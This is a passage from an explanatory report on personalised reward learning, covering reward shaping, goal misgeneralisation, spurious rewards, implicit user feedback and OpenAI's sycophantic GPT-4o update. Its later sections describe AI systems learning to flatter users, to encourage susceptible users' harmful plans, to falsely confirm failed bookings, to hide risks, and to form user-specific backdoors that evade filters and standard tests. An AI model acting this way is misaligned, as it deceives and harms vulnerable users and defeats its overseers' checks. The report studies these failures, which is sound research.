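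The models did use the list. Including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on new data reached only 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked, instead of which answers the user had preferred. P-TTT is less likely to rely on such shortcuts because swapping the labels reverses its update, just as Omar's choice gave him the opposite weights to Ines's. But these models had only about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use the labels better. The ideal rate is also not necessarily 100 per cent, because someone with opposite tastes in style may still prefer a true answer to a false one.

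Text can also make answers worse. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) studied 550 conversations from 50 real users of a chatbot. Language models inferred facts about these users, and human annotators checked the results. A common error was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. The models also marked 40 to 60 per cent of the facts as relevant to a new request, whereas each annotator marked only about 20 per cent.

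Annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers no better than generic ones, even when the answers were personalised with facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Several language models acting as judges gave the personalised answers higher ratings than the annotators did, particularly when the answers mentioned the user's interests outright. This casts doubt on a result for P-GenRM, also judged by language models, in which training raised a policy's average score for personalisation from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5.

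Zhang, Liu and August trained pooled reward models to predict annotators' ratings of personalised answers, and the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. The annotators were judging on behalf of other people, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. The result is therefore evidence against using one standard for personalised answers, but provides little evidence about reward models fitted to each user.

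Zhang, Lin and colleagues compare the two approaches most directly. The table below shows the percentage of real users' choices that each model predicted correctly. All the models are versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no information about the user | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Prompt with past choices | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Prompt asking for a description of the user and criteria | 62.2 | 58.3 |
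| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Trained reward model with a written description | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |

Giving the prompted model a user's past choices improved its results, and working out criteria from those choices improved them more. But the pooled reward model, which had no information about the individual, beat every prompt. It had learned from thousands of other choices what people on these platforms tend to like, and this helped more than a few facts about one person. VPL did much worse than the pooled model here but matched it in Cai and colleagues' tests, so its results seem to depend heavily on the data and the implementation.

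A stronger model, o3, narrowed the gap. With a prompt that asked for a description and criteria, it reached 69.1 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.9 per cent on PRISM, ahead of the much smaller pooled reward model on both. P-GenRM still did better, but it combines the two approaches, since it was trained on people's choices and expresses each user's preferences in words. Ma and colleagues similarly found that general reward models became less accurate when a user's raw history was added to the prompt, but that criteria another model had inferred from the history restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

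These experiments compare predictions of which answer a user will choose, not the answers users would receive. In PReF's test with real users, its answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o had no information about the user, and it might have done as well if it had read the user's replies to the same 10 or 20 questions. A fairer test would add a third answer, written with the user's past choices in the prompt, to the blind comparison between answers based on the user's own reward and a stranger's.

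## When a different reward does not produce the wanted behaviour, 1999 to 2026

A reward model can predict a user's choices well and still fail to produce the behaviour that user wants. Very different rewards can train robots to behave identically, and two language models trained with the same reward can behave differently. For some wanted behaviours, no reward over the agent's existing states will work. A language model also starts with tendencies that a user's reward may be too weak to change.

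### Different rewards, same behaviour

If Ines doubles every reward she gives, her robot's total for every policy doubles too, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a much less obvious change is also harmless. They were studying shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards to speed up learning. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add this to its reward:

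F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy is the same whatever the potentials, because the agent loses on the next step what it gained for entering a state. Over an endless run, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

The robot from the beginning of this report has two states, "near" and "far". Approaching leaves the person near, staying leaves the person far, and γ is 0.9. Ines likes the robot to come over and then stop. In this example, "near" has a potential of 5 and "far" has a potential of 0.

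| State | Action | Ines's reward | Added | New reward | Best total before | Best total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person far | Approach | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Person far | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Person near | Approach | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 9 | 4 |
| Person near | Stay | 1 | −5 | −4 | 10 | 5 |

The robot behaves as before under the new rewards, because both totals for "near" have dropped by 5 and staying is still better. Yet anyone reading those rewards would think that Ines hates the robot staying still beside her, since it now loses 4 points for staying and only half a point for approaching. A myopic robot given the same rewards would approach in both states. The additions are harmless only if the agent discounts by the same γ as the formula.

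Researchers therefore can't tell whether two users want different things from their reward records alone, and have to compare the policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. Because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, it is also hard to infer the reward from behaviour, though the paper cites earlier work in which watching someone do several tasks removed some of the ambiguity.

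Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to such additions. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. With a potential based on distance and γ = 1, moving away would subtract exactly the reward that moving closer had added, so the added rewards over a full circle would sum to zero. The positive circuits that Knox and Stone found would also disappear, but only if trainers took back their praise whenever the agent retreated.

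Shaping can still affect how an agent behaves while it is learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or has the potentials added to its initial value estimates. Shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the learner's starting point, which an experiment on reward alone should hold fixed.

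### Wishes that no reward expresses

For any single deterministic policy, there is a reward that picks it out, but a user may accept several policies and reject the rest. Suppose Omar's robot can pass him on the left or the right, both in the hall and in the kitchen. He doesn't mind which side it chooses as long as it passes on the same side in both places, so that he knows which way to step. He accepts "always left" and "always right" and rejects the two mixed policies.

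No reward over these two states makes the two consistent policies, always left and always right, the only optimal ones. If both are optimal, left and right must both be best actions in the hall and in the kitchen. A robot that goes left in the hall and right in the kitchen then also takes a best action in each room, so its policy is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues give the reverse of this example, in which the agent must take a different action in each state, and also mention an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Skalse and Abate state the general rule that a reward can make a set of policies optimal only if the set consists of every policy that sticks to certain permitted actions in each state. So no reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

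Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which every acceptable policy must earn more than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not tie for first place. This helps with some wishes. Suppose Omar would put up with the robot humming in the hall or in the kitchen, but not in both. If humming earns slightly less than silence in each room, humming in both earns the least. The looser requirement doesn't help with passing on the same side. If the side has no effect on where the robot goes next, the totals of the two consistent policies add up to the same amount as those of the two mixed ones, so the consistent policies can't both earn more than both mixed ones.

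Abel and colleagues tested how often rewards fail to express a set of acceptable policies by drawing random sets in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Real users' wishes are not random sets, however, and Omar loses little in practice, since he can reward passing on the left and get a robot that always does so.

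They also found that even if a wish can be expressed as a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both. A reward that works in Omar's flat could therefore fail in his office, although he wants the same thing in both places.

### Adding memory, and the conditions for a reward to exist

An engineer can solve Omar's problem by adding the side the robot last used to its state and giving a reward of 1 for repeating it. The robot will then choose a side and keep to it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that later work by Abel and others resolved the two-state example by constructing a richer state. But this solution changes the state as well as the reward, as giving Ines's robot a clock did.

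Bowling and colleagues take the reward hypothesis in their title from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between histories. They proved that a reward based only on the latest step, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step, can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new. They have also published a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

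| Condition | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The user can rank any two prospects or call them equally good | Ines cares about privacy and company but can't compare them |
| Transitivity | The ranking has no cycles | She prefers a quiet robot to a fast one, a fast one to a tidy one, and a tidy one to a quiet one |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order | She wants the fastest robot whose average noise stays below a limit |
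| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst prospects is exactly as good as a middling one | She would accept no risk of the robot knocking her over, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows, but not reverse it | Omar wants the robot to pass on the left in the kitchen only if it did so in the hall |

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a single number can't represent people's values when those values have no common scale. Software that learns a reward from Ines's choices will therefore set an exchange rate between privacy and company that she never agreed to.

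Memory can also help an agent act on its attitude to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If a predictable total matters enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward. It can do this only if its state records that reward.

The theorem doesn't show that real people's wishes meet its conditions. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. This distinction is little help to a robot that has to learn its owner's goals from the owner's behaviour.

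### One reward, two lessons

Even when a reward expresses exactly what the user wants, the agent may learn something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges hazards to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent plays competently but pursues the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either.

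An agent can often reach a goal it isn't pursuing, so its score can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but it didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the researchers suggest that the trained agent scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

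Training on more varied levels solved the problem without any change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

This could easily happen at home. If Ines always sits in the living room when she wants company, a robot that recognises both rooms and people might learn either to find her or to go to the living room. Her rewards fit both policies until she wants company in the kitchen. More button presses in the living room won't help, even if she times them carefully.

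With language models, whether a reward works can depend on earlier training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training. Each one received 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, with a reward for correct answers. A checkpoint from early in the model's original training improved by 0.4 percentage points on average, while one from the end of the main phase improved by 79.5 points, starting from only 2.5 per cent.

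Testing the checkpoints beforehand would not have shown how they would respond to the reward. Of two that started at 3.5 per cent, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent. These experiments measured skill rather than fit with users' preferences, but they suggest that two assistants with similar test scores may respond very differently to the same user's rewards.

### Rewarding the means as well as the end

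In CoinRun, the reward was right but the training levels were too alike, whereas confusing means with ends makes the reward itself slightly wrong. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states, which can be applied to the robot that brings Ines her post. The robot earns nothing while it waits at the front door, and at each step there is a small chance that post arrives and the robot takes it to her desk. Standing at her desk interrupts her, so it earns a reward of −1. Handing over the post earns a large reward, and the robot then returns to the door.

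Suppose the chance of post is 1 in 100 at each step and a delivery is worth 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them at the door, so a robot that delivers the post earns 99/102, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a reward model gives 5 for each step the robot stands at the desk with the post, because this usually leads to a delivery. Under this reward, delivering earns 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the desk earns 5. The robot therefore stays there with the post forever, and Ines gets −1 per step, the worst result possible. Any reward above about 1 for standing at the desk would have the same effect.

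The robot in the example fails because it can't return quickly to the state Ines values most, and because it can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful only as a step on the way. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge for a learned reward. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung. The learned reward was high there, and completing the level would have ended the game.

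Reward models fitted to comparisons are prone to this error. A person choosing between two clips may prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but the usual method assumes they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the fitted reward for each state equals the state's long-run value plus a constant. The agent is then rewarded for progress towards a goal at every step, even when it makes no further progress.

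Potential-based shaping avoids this. With γ = 1 and a potential of 5 for standing at the desk, the robot would gain 5 on arriving, lose 5 on leaving and gain nothing by hovering.

The theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example. For more realistic cases, Marklund and colleagues offer plausible stories, such as one about an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the therapist earned reward whenever a patient resisted a compulsion for a minute, it would stop earning reward from that patient once the patient was cured.

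### How the starting model limits the reward

Under RLHF, a language model reaches its optimum when the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), is the same for every response it might give. Otherwise, it could do better by shifting probability from one response to another. Solving for π gives the formula used earlier for short and long answers:

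π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The reward therefore multiplies the starting probability, ρ, rather than replacing it. The table shows the final probability of a behaviour whose reward is 1 higher than every other behaviour's.

| Starting probability | Final probability at β = 0.1 | Final probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.007 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.000007 |
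| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A behaviour with a starting probability of 0.001 becomes almost certain under the weak penalty but remains rare under the strong one. A behaviour that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Two users with equally strong preferences may therefore get very different results if one wants short answers, which the model often gives already, and the other wants a style it almost never uses.

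Multiplying every reward by five at β = 0.5 has the same effect as reducing β to 0.1. Doubling the rewards did not change how Ines's household robot behaved, but it would change how her chatbot behaves if the penalty stayed fixed.

Training may fall short of this optimum because the model learns only from responses it produces. A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 responses. The starting model matters even without a penalty. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a single training step with a formula of the same shape, in which the new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the advantage.

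### Better mathematics from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how far a language model's existing habits can determine the outcome of training. They trained models on maths problems, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Normally, a program gives 1 if the final answer is correct. They replaced this rule with progressively worse ones and tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 49.4 per cent of them before this training.

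| The model received 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer it had given most often in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of its answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random, regardless of the answer, produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But they rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the rewards were correct.

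Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9 per cent with code and 28.0 per cent without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

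Code can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python, the gain from rewarding the format disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained.

### Why random rewards could help

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a word's probability. The limit is proportional, so if it is 20 per cent, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards can then strengthen common behaviours more than rare ones. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

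Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. It never did so on problems published later. On new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's reasoning.

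Chen and colleagues disagree with both accounts. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn anything from it, and they also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as their explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper.

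Mao and colleagues tested whether answer quality alone could explain the difference. They took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of the main training phase and another from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned them random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

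| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

With the same answers and the same rewards, the later checkpoint gained more on average, so the difference must have come from the model itself. The problems were newly generated, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the gain. But when Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to twelve checkpoints from the later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three.

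*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards in this kind of training, describes the question as open because the earlier studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also partly compatible, since a model could have memorised some of the test and also have a useful habit that training happens to strengthen.

The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends training with spurious rewards as a routine check on new methods. A personalisation study could do this by training a second copy of the assistant on the same user's rewards, shuffled among the answers. If the user liked both copies equally well, the improvement could not have come from what the user chose to reward.

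## Assistants that learn from their users' reactions, 2023 to 2026

Few people will answer 20 questions to train a personal reward model, but everyone who uses an assistant reacts to it. They press thumbs up or thumbs down, thank it, reword the question or close the window. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe why companies want to train on these reactions. The reactions are free, satisfied users use a product more, and a model that learns from its users may come to suit each of them better. The last reason assumes that a reaction shows what the person wants.

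### What a reaction means

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an explicit signal, because the user gives it to judge an answer. It doesn't explain the judgement, and most people seldom give one. Rewording a question, leaving and continuing the conversation are implicit signals, by-products of using the assistant. They are far more plentiful, but as ambiguous as a trainer's silence. Ines may reword a question because the answer missed the point, while Omar may reword his because a good answer gave him a better idea. Someone who leaves may have found what they needed or given up.

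Recommender systems, which choose the news or films to show people, have long used clicks as a stand-in for satisfaction. In AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), Jessica Maghakian and Akanksha Saran point out that rewarding clicks promotes clickbait. A reward that works well for one type of user often works badly for another, because people use the same product in different ways.

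*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the agent should work out for itself what users' reactions mean. The agent never receives a reward, but acts, observes a reaction, and assumes that the reaction depends on a hidden reward. This is impossible without further assumptions, and Maghakian and Saran explain two that make it work: random actions must seldom please the user, and the user must react consistently.

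The agent can then reason backwards from a reaction to the action that probably caused it. Suppose an assistant has ten ways of answering a certain kind of question and picks one at random, and Ines likes only one of them. She says thanks after 80 per cent of the answers she likes and 5 per cent of the rest. When she says thanks, the probability that she has just seen the answer she likes is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

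Before a user reacts, the probability that the assistant's answer was good is 0.1. Omar says thanks mainly to get out of a conversation that is going nowhere. He says it after 80 per cent of bad answers and 5 per cent of good ones, and otherwise leaves without a word. His thanks therefore lowers the probability to less than 0.01, while leaving silently raises it to about 0.35. The assistant doesn't need to know these habits in advance, because it can learn from experience which actions each person's reactions point to. It can then treat a reaction that narrows the likely actions to a few as a sign of reward.

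This reasoning fails if a rare reaction means that something has gone badly wrong. Maghakian and Saran give the example of a dog that shakes with fear at a neighbour's lawnmower. A learner that recognises only "pleased" and "not pleased" would take the shaking for pleasure, because it is rare, and would try to cause more of it. Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, had seen this happen with data from a live product, where the learner sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions. They added a third hidden state so that the learner could distinguish indifferent users from dissatisfied ones, and supplied some labelled examples to show which of the two extreme states was satisfaction and which was dissatisfaction.

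In a test on image recommendations for Windows users, the method earned as many positive reactions as the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand over many years, and fewer negative ones. On a set of recorded Facebook reactions, it learned a different reward function for each type of reader and gave all the types consistently good recommendations. Earlier versions of Facebook's formula had favoured some types over others. This is good evidence that software can learn how groups express approval, but individuals supply much less data than groups.

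*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to interactions with several turns, such as conversations. Its algorithm has a guaranteed limit on regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy. Over T conversations, total regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the limit on average regret per conversation shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many conversations. This limit covers the worst case, and a real user may be much easier to learn from, but it does not guarantee that an assistant could learn one person's signals within a few days.

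Even a perfect reading of a user's reactions would show only whether the answer pleased them. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an answer can please users and still be far from good.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

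OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

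OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it has 60 per cent, the candid answer trails by 0.2, and the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not give the real weights in either of its accounts of the episode.

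The update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to pass.

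OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. TAMER also relied on immediate feedback, but on the assumption that the trainer had already considered an action's consequences. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job tonight may be asking because they haven't yet considered the consequences.

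The episode is limited evidence about personal reward, because OpenAI pooled everyone's ratings and gave everyone the same model. People who dislike flattery got it too, and might have avoided it with a reward model of their own. People who enjoy flattery might have received even more, since nobody else's ratings would have offset theirs. The update also changed several things at once, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, the episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can favour answers that the company, and many of the same users a few days later, considered bad.

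### A model that misled only some of its users

Williams and colleagues had already studied, in simulation, what happens when a model learns from user ratings and can get good ones by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings better than ordinary RLHF, which needs comparisons between answers. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

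| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, when the booking tool was broken | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that revealed the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

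These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had shown almost none of them beforehand except in some of the advice conversations. In the booking setting, users could not see that the tool had failed and tended to give the model lower ratings for admitting an error, so a false confirmation was rated higher than an honest report of the failure.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate hearing a difficult truth, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background text implied that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.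 It did so even when the background text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

A minority of 2 per cent had this much influence because the model could recognise its members from the background text. Suppose susceptible users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and all the others do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, while encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else sound advice earns 1. The majority's ratings could not offset the minority's, because the model could give each group the answers that group rewarded, as a personalised system is supposed to do.

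Williams and colleagues trained one model for all users, who differed in their descriptions as well as their rewards. They expect the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user, though they did not train any. A personal model would not need to identify the susceptible user, because that user would supply all of its ratings.

Harm to a small group is hard to detect. If the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of conversations, an inspector who reads 100 chosen at random has a 13 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model trained with a group of users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored no worse than the original.

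Their remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at 75 per cent of the total, but it improved scores on the standard tests. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped inventing confirmations and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect.

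Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help either. After training in which 10 per cent of users were susceptible, it almost always justified its harmful answers as good for the person, sometimes misreading the conversation to do so. It is unclear whether this text reflects how the model reached its answers, since earlier research has found that written reasoning can misrepresent the process behind an answer.

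The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic because the simulated users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience. Their strongest argument is that the result matters even if only a few real users behave like the susceptible simulated ones. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on real raters' judgments learned to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions. Those models had no information about individual raters, so they could exploit only weaknesses that many people share.

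Williams and colleagues repeated their experiments with the Gemma-2 family, up to a version with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in that family too. The effect is therefore not limited to one small model. But these experiments are limited evidence about the much more capable models behind assistants in 2026, which might resist training on users' reactions better or win approval in subtler ways.

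Long-term feedback, OpenAI's proposed remedy, may not help either. A user's later ratings may show that advice turned out badly, but an agent that plans for later ratings also has more time to influence the user who gives them. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training rather than to longer horizons being safer.

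### How ChatGPT, Dots and Muse adapt to one person

By 2026, personalised assistants were ordinary products, but the best-documented ones adapted mainly by storing information about the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. It looks for whatever seems relevant to a request and uses it in the answer. A user who says she is vegetarian and later asks for a dinner menu should get one without meat, even though she never rewarded a vegetarian answer.

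OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. At its launch in April 2024, the feature mostly saved information when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking ChatGPT to remember something. From April 2025, a background process also collected information from past chats. A 2026 version of that process combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026".

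In reinforcement learning terms, the text ChatGPT stores about a user changes the state, while the policy and the reward stay the same for everyone. Users' reactions can still enter training separately. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. If OpenAI trains on a user's data, the data help shape the next model for everyone, whereas the stored text shapes that user's own answers.

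ChatGPT users can view and correct a summary of what it has stored about them, and can tell it not to mention a subject again. This control is incomplete because the summary leaves things out and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

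Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf between conversations, appear to work in a similar way. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, but all run on the same model, GPT-6 Astra. The user gives the agent a goal, connects apps and decides what it may do alone. Its memory carries over when the user switches from the ChatGPT app to text messages. The notes describe memory, connections and permissions but do not mention training a separate model for each owner. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026).

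OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced an earlier feature that does ask for reactions. It researches topics for users unprompted, guided by their chats, their connected apps and their feedback on what they found useful. OpenAI could use this feedback to update a model, but could equally store it as another note about the user.

It is also unclear whether Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, learns by keeping notes or by changing its parameters with every chat. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that offers ideas and helps people meet their goals without waiting for instructions. Meta also describes it as "learning from conversations" and getting sharper over time, which could be true of either method. The difference matters to the agent's owner, who could delete a note but could not easily find or undo a change in the parameters.

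### Who should set the limits

Kirk and colleagues argued early on for limits on personalisation in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). They weighed benefits such as greater satisfaction against risks such as echo chambers, in which an assistant keeps confirming what a user already believes. They proposed three tiers of control. Laws would forbid some behaviour for everyone, organisations could add their own restrictions, and users could adjust the rest.

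Williams and colleagues warn of a more serious danger, that the same process could create a backdoor. Security researchers use this term for harmful behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue is present. Here the cue would be one user's profile, and that user could create the backdoor through ratings alone, on purpose or by accident.

The argument for letting users decide how an assistant behaves is that they differ so much. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. It promised them more control, but only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible". In its second account, OpenAI defended a shared standard, writing that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly and that its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. These positions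 conflict when a user really does want a flattering assistant.

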